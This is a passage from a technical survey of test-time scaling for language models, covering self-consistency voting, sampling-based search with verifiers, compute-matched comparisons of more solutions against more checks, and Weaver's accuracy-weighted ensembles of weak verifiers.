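Self-consistency submits the answer 1, and sampling-based search submits 601. Repeated checking mattered because a solution with the wrong answer 6 could pass 38 of its 50 checks. With one check per solution, 601 would usually have tied with at least one wrong answer. The number of samples also mattered, because a random half of the 200 solutions would have left out the correct one half the time.

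### Implicit scaling

Zhao and colleagues found that the search chose a correct answer more often as the number of candidates, k, increased, even though a larger pool should make selection harder. They call this effect implicit scaling. They measured it only on questions for which at least one candidate was correct, which they call ambiguous questions, always using 50 checks per candidate and no tie-break.

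Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality. The verifier may reject a correct solution that skips a step or contains a harmless slip, while a more rigorous one passes nearly every check. A larger pool is more likely to include a rigorous solution. Suppose one solution in ten is correct and one correct solution in five is rigorous. Ten samples then have an 18% chance of including a rigorous correct solution, and 200 samples have a 98% chance.

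The effect is consistent with the precision ceiling because the search submits the top-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. Implicit scaling occurs when correct answers are especially common among the highest-scoring answers.

The experiment does not establish that better writing is the reason. Zhao and colleagues did not rate the solutions for rigour or vary rigour on its own. Anything that gives correct solutions more of the highest scores could produce the same rise, including chance variation around a higher average. Replacing some correct solutions with clearer versions of the same argument, and leaving the rest of the pool unchanged, would test the explanation directly.

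The data also limit how far the finding generalises. With one candidate, accuracy on ambiguous questions is 100% by definition, so it has to fall before it can rise. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, but every run drew on the same 200 solutions per question. They also excluded questions that voting already answered correctly. Since AIME had 11 questions with at least one correct candidate and voting solved four, the AIME trend comes from at most seven questions.

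Zhao and colleagues expect verification to become more accurate as models write sounder solutions. *Variation in Verification* supports only part of this. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, but did not reject wrong answers more often on them. A stronger generator also writes more convincing wrong solutions, and a larger pool of solutions is more likely to include one of these as well.

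### Comparing candidates and rewriting them

Language models often overlook an error when they read a single solution but can identify it once they know where to look. Two solutions with different answers must diverge somewhere, so comparing them narrows the search for the error. In the tie-break, the model reads both solutions, lists their disagreements, traces each to its source and decides which side is right.

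| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Search without tie-break | Search with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (of 500) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (of 200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (of 15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, the search did worse than voting when it relied on 50 separate checks per answer. The three best candidates for a question had an average score of almost 0.9, so the scores did little to separate them. The search no longer did worse than voting once Zhao and colleagues added a few hundred comparisons among the top candidates.

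A model reasons better when it writes out its thinking, but the resulting text is harder to check than an orderly proof. Rewriting the solution addresses this problem. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to rewrite from the prompt and checked 1,080 solutions to MATH problems and 120 solutions to AIME 2023 problems, 20 times each.

| Prompt | MATH: correct accepted | MATH: wrong accepted | AIME: correct accepted | AIME: wrong accepted |
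|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rewriting | 86% | 17% | 93% | 7% |
| Without rewriting | 84% | 18% | 89% | 12% |
| Parts checked in separate conversations | 81% | 23% | 89% | 14% |

For a generator that is right 30% of the time, the AIME figures imply that rewriting raises the precision ceiling from 76% to 85%, while the MATH figures imply a rise of only about two points. The larger AIME gain is less certain because the AIME solutions cover just six questions. Splitting a solution into parts and checking them in separate conversations was worse than either alternative on MATH and no better on AIME.

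### How well models check without guidance

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark to measure how well models verify answers when given only a short prompt. Each entry pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question, taken from cases left over from the search experiments. The model judges a single solution in one task, and in the other it sees both and has to identify the correct one. A further set contains flawed solutions that a verifier should reject even though they reach the right answer by luck.

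| Model | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Flawed rejected | Correct one of two identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| Random guessing | 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

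GPT-4o accepted more than two thirds of the wrong solutions and did worse than chance at choosing between two solutions. Models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were much better at choosing. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the share of wrong solutions that o1-preview rejected from 68.8% to 79.4%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share from 22.5% to 17.5%.

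The percentages come from old models and deliberately difficult cases, so they are weak evidence of how well verification works on ordinary questions. The set of flawed solutions also seems to contain only about nine, because every majority-of-five result on it is a multiple of one ninth.

### Newer models as their own verifiers

Reasoning models have become better at checking other models' work, but a separate check of their own answers often adds little. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its answer while writing it may leave few errors that it can find later. Bias may also limit the gain, because reasoning training made both Qwen families more likely to accept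 their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues used one yes-or-no check per answer, so their results don't rule out gains from comparing answers.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had open models score their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. With 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, scoring in pairs raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 66.1% to 73.3%. When both methods used 64 calls for generation and checking combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of programming problems with paired scoring and 33% with single scoring.

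Single scores failed partly because they clustered at the top. On one problem, the model gave a perfect score to 12 of its 16 programs, although only four were correct. On another, it gave the only correct program 8 out of 10 and a wrong one 10, while comparison ranked the correct program first.

The same pattern appears in a much stronger model. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 pairs of programs. It was right 86% of the time when it compared the two programs and 59% when it scored each one on its own. On 64 hard problems with 20 candidates each, 280 single checks per problem led to a correct submission 26% of the time, while only 40 comparisons led to one 23% of the time. The full method, which also rewrites candidates using criticisms from the comparisons, reached 50%, but much of that gain came from better candidates.

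Scoring each answer separately sometimes works better than comparing answers. On mathematical proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong grader scoring each proof separately picked better proofs than knockout or all-pairs tournaments did. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, got the best results by combining single scores with tournaments. They also found that the wording of the prompt matters a lot. When one Qwen3 model judged each of the same proofs five times and took the majority verdict, 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct with one prompt and 58% with another.

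Training can also improve self-checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

Repeated self-checking can help a system produce strong results, but it can still miss errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad using three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The versions wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round, and two of them each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks, then ranked the finalists using 48 more scores for each. The official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

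The system's verifier and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference between these estimates and the actual score came from two problems on which the submitted proofs earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models share, which more judgments from the same verifiers would not remove.

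## More solutions or more checks at the same compute

Zhao and colleagues' search used far more tokens to check answers than to write them. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked what self-consistency would achieve with the whole compute budget. Lifshitz and colleagues had plotted accuracy against the total number of queries, but Singhi and colleagues also counted the length of each check.

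### Charging for verification

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a check takes T_V, then S solutions with V checks each take

2P × (S × T_S + S × V × T_V)

operations. Let λ be T_V / T_S, the length of a check relative to a solution. Dividing by 2P × T_S, the compute for one solution, gives the total cost in units of one solution:

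C = S(1 + λV)

Self-consistency uses no checks, so V is 0 and C equals S. In the main experiment, solutions could be up to 1,024 tokens long and checks up to 2,048, so λ is 2. With 32 checks per solution, generating and checking one solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, and four solutions take 260. Self-consistency could generate 260 solutions with the same compute.

The formula assumes that the same model generates and checks solutions, and it calculates λ from the maximum lengths, not the actual ones. It also leaves out the compute used for reading. This omission favours verification, because every check has to read a full solution.

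### Where checking overtakes voting

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated solutions to 128 problems from MATH. Singhi and colleagues trained the same model as a generative verifier. Llama wrote four solutions to each training problem, and GPT-4o, which could see the reference solution, wrote four checks of each solution. The researchers kept the checks with correct verdicts, balanced approvals against rejections, and fine-tuned Llama on them. In the test, the system scored each solution by the verifier's probability of answering "Yes", averaged over that solution's checks, and chose the solution with the highest score (best-of-n).

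With 32 checks per solution, the system matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions, but it used about 16 times as much compute because each solution and its checks took 65 units. When Singhi and colleagues varied the number of checks and compared total compute, the verifier still needed 8 times as much as self-consistency to match it. With 128 times the compute, it did 3.8% better than self-consistency's best result.

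Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so 128 times that compute is roughly 16,400 units. This is close to the largest combination in the experiment, 256 solutions with 32 checks each. The gain is at most five more correct answers on 128 problems. The same compute could generate almost 1,900 solutions with Llama-3.3-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters, but the study does not compare verification with using a larger generator.

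Singhi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and benchmarks. The table gives compute as a multiple of what self-consistency used.

| Generator | Benchmark | Verifier | Compute to match | Compute for a gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | trained | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
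| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | prompted only | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | prompted only | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | prompted only | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

In every row, voting did better at low budgets and checking did better at high ones, but the multiples vary widely. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that can write up to 32,768 tokens for either a solution or a check, so λ is 1. Its crossover came early, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem.

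Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often too rare to win a vote. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the trained verifier's relative gain over self-consistency reached 30%, a gain that would raise a success rate of 30%, for example, to 39%.

The quality of each check also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, when only prompted to check solutions, needed up to 16 times as much compute as the version trained to do so to reach the same accuracy, even though the trained version's checks could be twice as long. In most cases, good results required at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that single verdicts were noisy. A verifier that needed only four checks would reduce the compute per solution from 65 units to 9.

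### Splitting a budget between solutions and checks

A developer who decides to use a verifier still has to choose S and V. Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for this choice, using up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution on MATH. For each number of solutions, they increased the number of checks, plotted the success rate against total compute, and smoothed the curve. The highest curve at each compute budget shows the best number of solutions for that budget. They fitted a power law relating these best values to the budget, and did the same for checks.

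For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions S grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution V as C^0.39, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best S is therefore about 3.7 times as large and the best V about 2.5 times as large. If 16 solutions with 8 checks each were best at one budget, then by this rule about 59 solutions with 20 checks each would be best at ten times that budget.

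For the other two models, the best number of solutions also grew faster with compute than the best number of checks per solution. The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Ten times the compute would mean 5.6 times as many solutions for Qwen and 4.9 times as many for the larger Llama. When V is large, nearly all the compute goes into S × V checks, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.96 for the smaller Llama, 1.07 for Qwen and 1.12 for the larger Llama. A sum above 1 cannot hold indefinitely, because the checks would eventually need more compute than the budget allows. The exponents are therefore rough fits over a limited range and a doubtful basis for a fixed rule.

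The rule also assumes that the length of a check is fixed. Doubling λ takes as much compute as doubling V, but the two may not be equally useful. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in the steps of difficult mathematical solutions, tested both. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer in a single check, its score for classifying steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority votes over many short checks brought no substantial gain. A developer with compute left for verification might therefore do better to lengthen the checks before adding more of them.

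### Reward models that write no reasoning

Most of the cost of a generative verifier comes from the text it writes. A reward model only has to read the solution. For verifiers that differ in size from the generator, λ becomes roughly

λ = (verifier parameters × tokens it processes) / (generator parameters × tokens it writes)

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion. The ratio of parameters alone would make λ about 0.05. The reward model also reads only the final write-up, not the generator's long reasoning, and scoring 32 solutions took 2.0% of the compute used to generate them. On one GPU, generation took 1,434 seconds and scoring took 1.66 seconds.

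Montgomery and colleagues used these scores for best-of-n and for two methods that combine them with the vote. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If the four solutions to Tim's cable bill (42, 34, 42 and 50) scored 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, then 34 would win with a total of 0.9, against 0.7 for 42. Pessimistic verification takes an answer's average score and subtracts 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), where N is the number of solutions and n is the number that share the answer. The penalty is largest for answers that appear only once. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 32 solutions.

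| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-n | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The reward model alone did worse than voting on three of the four benchmarks, but combining it with the vote beat voting alone on all four, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. These gains are small, and the published margins of error cover only the random choice of candidate solutions, not the choice of problems. But the reward model adds just 2% to the compute, and using that compute to add one more solution to every 50 would hardly change a vote, so even a small gain is worth having.

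This result also suggests a weakness in the test by Singhi and colleagues, which compared self-consistency only with best-of-n. A verifier that adds to the vote instead of replacing it might have overtaken self-consistency sooner. *OPV* (2025) offers some support with a generative verifier on AIME 2025. Weighted voting reached 73.3%, 6.7 points above a plain vote, while best-of-n drew closer to the plain vote as the number of solutions grew. However, the comparison gives both voting methods 64 solutions and does not count the compute used to check each solution 64 times.

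A reward model adds little compute only if it is small relative to the generator. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) pairs a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Under the paper's compute estimate, one full pass of the reward model over the generated text takes more than twice as much compute as generating it.

A verifier can avoid even this reading by using the hidden states, the numerical representations that the generator computes as it writes. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained such a verifier with only about 2 million parameters. In 15 of 16 settings, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text, although a 7-billion-parameter reward model remained better on the harder benchmarks. Their main comparisons are with other verifiers, so they do not establish an advantage over voting.

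In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave a one-layer verifier the hidden states of all candidates at once, so that it could use their agreement as well as their content. Judging 16 candidates took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that writes out its choice. The verifier is fast enough to score intermediate answers during generation, and stopping once one scores highly enough saves generation compute. This reached the same accuracy as the other verifiers in less than half the time. The generator had only 1.5 billion parameters, and both methods require its internals, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually provide.

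### Whether the crossover has moved

A small reward model combined with voting beats voting alone at nearly the same compute, so the crossover has almost disappeared. With generative verifiers, whether more checks beat more solutions depends on which model does the checking.

Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. Writing one check took about 1.5 times as much compute as writing a solution. With one check per solution, Heimdall never beat the reward model plus voting, even with 128 solutions. With two checks, it did better on AIME 2025 above 2.2 × 10^16 operations, the compute for about 35 solutions. In Singhi and colleagues' main experiment, the trained verifier needed the compute for about 1,000 solutions just to match plain voting. The crossover therefore came much earlier with Heimdall, and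 against a stronger baseline. This may be because Heimdall was trained to reason, or because its scores were also combined with the vote. The result is based on only 30 problems.

Montgomery and colleagues report that their reward model's largest advantage over Heimdall is 15.3 points, at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. This gap is weak evidence about the quality of either verifier because, by their timings, Heimdall can check only one or two solutions twice in that time, while the reward model can score at least 16.

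Small models that check their own work have not reached the point where checking beats sampling more solutions at the same compute. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. In one method, the model wrote eight solutions and then picked the best in a single call. With the two smaller models, this scored 4.9 to 14.1 points below self-consistency (majority voting) at equal numbers of generated tokens. With the largest model, the gap was about 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Methods in which the largest model criticised and rewrote its answer still did clearly worse than voting.

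Mirzaei also measured compute with the tokens read included. The model that picked among eight solutions read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both reading and writing widened the largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

A stronger checker can be an efficient use of compute, particularly if the system calls it only when needed. Agrawal and colleagues called their checker only when the four solutions disagreed, which avoided checking about three quarters of the questions on GSM8K. When the checker reasoned freely, it added 21%, 49% and 69% to the tokens used on the three benchmarks and raised accuracy by 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points over voting. Four more solutions would have added about 100% to the tokens. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this, but the fourth solution had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so another four would probably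 have gained less than the checker did. They also did not test how well the checker would answer the questions itself. If it did well enough, the smaller models might be unnecessary.

More elaborate checking is not clearly worth the extra compute. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that rewrites each solution as a series of justified steps, has language models check every step, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 GPQA questions, using open models with 14 and 20 billion parameters, the system answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases. It wrote as many tokens per question as eight ordinary solutions. Voting over eight solutions, and answering only when enough of them agreed, also answered 35% of the questions and was right on 82.9% of those. The difference of 4.8 points has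 a 95% interval from −8.2 to +18.5, so either method could be better. Voting over 30 solutions answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those, but used 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier, counting tokens both read and written.

### Answers that cannot be counted

All these comparisons treat voting as the alternative to verification, and voting requires answers that a program can match and count. Gupta and colleagues chose GPQA because its answers are option letters, which are easy to match. Even in mathematics, a program has to detect when two expressions are equal, and Kim and colleagues found that voting became much less accurate as this matching got worse.

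Two good essays almost never share the same text, two correct programs can differ in every line, and an agent's work may consist of changes to dozens of files. Extra solutions of this kind are useless until something selects among them, so the 8-fold and 128-fold figures do not carry over directly. For such tasks, the alternative to verification is a single attempt, perhaps a longer one or one by a better model.

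Singh and colleagues tested such a case on SWE-bench Lite, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 issues. Submitting the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues. Having the same model score each patch separately raised this to 28.3%, and having it compare patches in pairs raised it to 33.3%. When judging patches, the model saw only the issue and the patches and could not run code. Writing eight patches took about eight times as much compute as writing one, before any checking. The experiment does not show what a single attempt with that budget would have achieved.

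## Weighting weak verifiers by their estimated accuracy

Singh and colleagues relied on one model to judge the patches, and BoN-MAV gave each of its aspect verifiers an equal vote. Equal votes waste information when some verifiers are much more accurate than others. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) presents a method that gives better verifiers more influence and needs very few labelled answers to identify them. The full paper, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, also contains the retest of MAV described earlier.

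Weaver combines 33 open reward models and LLM judges. On GPQA Diamond, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time. When at least 20 verifiers agreed, their joint choice was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly. Because agreement is a sign of correctness, Weaver uses it to estimate each verifier's accuracy.

### Turning scores into votes

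Weaver first rescales every verifier's scores to between 0 and 1. It then uses a threshold to turn each score into an approval or a rejection. Weaver sets the thresholds and estimates the share of correct answers using labels for about five to ten questions (1% of the benchmark).

Next, it drops verifiers that approve almost all answers or almost none. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it keeps only verifiers that approve a share in the same range. On harder benchmarks it drops verifiers that approve more than 80% of answers, and on easier ones it drops those that approve less than 20%.

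Without this filter, Weaver averaged 79.4% on four benchmarks, and its score on GPQA was 52.0% instead of 72.7%. The published results don't quite follow the rule, though. On MATH500, where 78% of answers are correct, the rule drops both the verifiers that accept almost everything and those that reject almost everything, which gave 90.8%. Dropping only the second kind gave 93.4%, which matches the headline score. Applying the rule to each benchmark would give an average of about 85%, while picking the best filter for each would give 87.4%, close to the headline average of 87.7%. Some of the headline score may therefore come from tuning that a developer with ten labelled questions could not reproduce.

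### Three verifiers of unequal accuracy

Suppose three verifiers judge two solutions to Tim's cable bill. Verifier A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time, on correct and wrong solutions alike. A approves the solution that ends in 34 and rejects the one that ends in 42, while B and C do the opposite. If each vote counts equally, 42 wins two to one.

Weighted voting compares how likely these verdicts would be if the solution were correct and if it were wrong. Let q be the share of solutions that are correct, and let t and f be a verifier's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates. The odds that a solution is correct are

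q / (1 − q) × (t / f for each verifier that approves) × ((1 − t) / (1 − f) for each verifier that rejects)

If half of all solutions are correct, the odds for 34 are 0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 4, a probability of 80%. The odds for 42 are 0.1/0.9 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.25, or 20%, so the system submits 34. If A were right only 65% of the time, 34 would have a probability of 45% and 42 would have 55%, so the system would submit 42. A outweighs B and C together only if it is right more than about 69% of the time.

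We can compute these accuracies from the agreement rates, without any labels. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A agrees with B on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of solutions, and with C equally often. B and C agree on only 52%. Let e be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, so e is 0 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their two values of e. The three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the square of A's e is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. A's e is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%.

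Weaver applies the same idea to every pair of verifiers, with separate values of t and f for each. For verifiers i and j, it assumes that

P(both approve) = q × t_i × t_j + (1 − q) × f_i × f_j

and it searches for the rates that best fit all the observed approvals. It then submits the candidate with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

The equation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, one verifier's verdict does not help predict another's. If C were an exact copy of B, the two would always agree, and the calculation above would rate them both 100% accurate and A only 58%. Real judges do share errors, and weighting alone cannot remove them. Iyengar, who measures the mistakes of ensembles such as Weaver, reports that one in three wrong answers on MATH-500 received approval from at least six of the eight LLM judges.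 The method also needs most verifiers to be better than chance, because verifiers that were wrong 90%, 60% and 60% of the time would produce the same agreement rates as verifiers that were right that often.

A developer could learn the weights from labelled answers instead, but this takes many labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of the labels to fit the weights by logistic regression, accuracy was 55.9% on GPQA and 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.1% and 90.2% for Weaver.

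### What weighting adds to equal votes

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and the verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
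| Equal weights, ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Equal weights, larger pool | 92.4 | 66.2 | 95.1 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

Weaver beats majority voting by 15.5 points and the ten reward models by 18.6. The second comparison is weak evidence about weighting, because those ten models are simply the top of a general leaderboard. The distillation results include a better baseline, an equal-weight ensemble that apparently uses the same verifiers as Weaver and averages 85.3%. About 13 of the 15.5 points therefore come from having a large pool of verifiers, and weighting adds only 2.4. The choice of filter can change accuracy by at least as much. Weighting helps most on GPQA, by about 6 points, and not at all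 on MMLU College.

A single verifier can also be enough. On MATH500, the best reward model, identified using the correct answers, scored 94.4%, higher than Weaver. On GPQA, combining different models helped more than repeating one. The best reward model scored 58.4% when asked once and 55.3% when asked five times with different prompts, while the five most accurate reward models together scored 64.1%.

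With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and verifiers no larger than 8 billion parameters, majority voting averaged 57.2% and Weaver 70.0%, while coverage was 97.4%. Much of the gap between Weaver and coverage probably can't be closed. On GPQA, the 8B model's coverage is 95.2%, higher than the 70B model's 81.0%, most likely because a model that guesses will eventually pick every option. Coverage on multiple-choice questions therefore overstates how often a verifier has sound reasoning to find.

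### Where the curves flatten

Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a curve to accuracy as the number of answers, K, grows:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × exp(−ζ × K^(−α)) × (1 − (1 − r)^(K^γ))

The exponential approximates the chance that the generated answers include a correct one, and the last factor approximates the chance that the system selects it. The ceiling is the accuracy the curve approaches with unlimited answers. For Weaver on GPQA with the 70B generator, the floor is 0.396, the ceiling 0.673, ζ 0.732, α 1.587, r 0.325 and γ 0.505. The table gives the fitted curves' values in per cent.

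| Answers | Coverage | Weaver | Equal weights | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| 10 | 67 | 59 | 57 | 46 |
| 32 | 75 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| 100 | 81 | 67 | 61 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 67 | 61 | 47 |

Accuracy barely improves after about 30 answers with majority voting or equally weighted verifiers, and after about 100 with Weaver. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, keeps rising, so its lead over Weaver's accuracy widens from 14 percentage points at 100 answers to 21 at 1,000.

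On the other three benchmarks, Weaver's ceiling is 0.9 to 2.7 points above the equal-weight ceiling. With the 8B generator, equal weights have the higher ceiling on MATH500 and MMLU-Pro. The fits also cast some doubt on the headline scores, because Weaver's 72.1% on GPQA is almost 5 points above the limit of its own fitted curve. The curve is based on averages over five runs, so the two must come from different settings.

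### What 33 verifiers cost

Running the full ensemble on 100 answers to one question takes 35.35 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations). To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 396 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and the answer, a process called distillation. They report that the small verifier lowers compute to 1.01 exaFLOPs and saves 99.97%, but a drop from 35.35 to 1.01 is only 97%. The figures are consistent if 1.01 includes generating the answers, since the small verifier adds only 0.57% to the compute for generation. Distillation would then remove 99.97% of the compute for verification and 97% of the total.

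On that reading, the compute for 100 unchecked answers is enough for only about three answers checked by the full ensemble. Checking is still more accurate on the fitted curves. With three answers, Weaver reaches about 52% on GPQA, while majority voting never gets past 47%. On the other three benchmarks, Weaver with three answers is 2 to 4 points above the highest accuracy voting reaches. Checking overtakes voting at a much smaller compute budget than in Singhi and colleagues' main experiment.

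The comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini does not account for this compute. It sets one answer from o3-mini against 100 answers from Llama and up to 3,300 verifier scores. Llama with the verifiers leads by an average of 1.0 point, but o3-mini is still ahead on MATH500 and GPQA. The researchers also tested reasoning models such as QwQ-32B as judges, and these might have answered the questions better than Llama did.

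The distilled verifier kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy after training on 80% of the data, scoring 71.8% on GPQA and 91.4% on MATH500. Its GPQA score fell to 63.1% with 50% of the data, 52.7% with 20%, and 42.6% with 5%, which is no better than submitting the first answer. The full ensemble must first score all the training examples, and the 99.97% reduction in compute doesn't count this step, so distillation saves compute overall only for a developer with many more questions of the same kind.

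Such a small model also ranks answers to graduate-level science questions surprisingly well. The paper describes the test only as an 80:20 split. If answers to the same question were on both sides of the split, the model could have learned which option Weaver favours on each question. Testing the model on an unseen benchmark would show whether it learned to verify.

### Weighted voting on other tasks

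A later test by another team suggests that weighting helps with some kinds of verifier and not others. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used Weaver to check whether room plans and posters matched a description. For each of 26 tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs to test a layout's geometry, and a person labelled about ten layouts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of approved layouts that are good with the share of good layouts that the system approves.

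| Verifiers | Rooms, equal votes | Rooms, Weaver | Posters, equal votes | Posters, Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| LLM judges reading the layout data | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| LLM judges viewing an image | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

With programs as verifiers, Weaver did best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 tasks. With LLM judges, it never beat equal voting, but there were only four judges, so it had few agreement rates to learn from. Weaver's own filter failed on these tasks, so the team replaced it with one that used the labelled layouts to remove poor programs. They describe using this filter only for Weaver, so it may account for part of Weaver's lead over equal voting.

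Results are also mixed when judges predict human ratings and preferences. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Weaver, combined 11 to 20 small LLM judges. On six classification and preference datasets, standard weak supervision, the family of methods Weaver belongs to, beat an equal vote on three and lost on three, twice by about 13 points.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains how such losses can happen. A weighted vote is the best possible rule if the judges' errors are independent. Otherwise, it can assign the wrong label a probability close to 1, even when every judge's accuracy is known exactly. CARE is designed to avoid this by estimating shared influences, such as a preference for long answers, separately from quality. One of its two versions beat the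 equal vote on all six datasets, by 3 to 21 points.

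## How shared errors limit panels and chains of verifiers

A theorem from 1785 supports the belief that more judges give better verdicts. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that when voters choose between two answers, are each right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Nine such voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. Later theorems of this kind often rest on the same two premises, which *Jury theorems* calls competence and independence.

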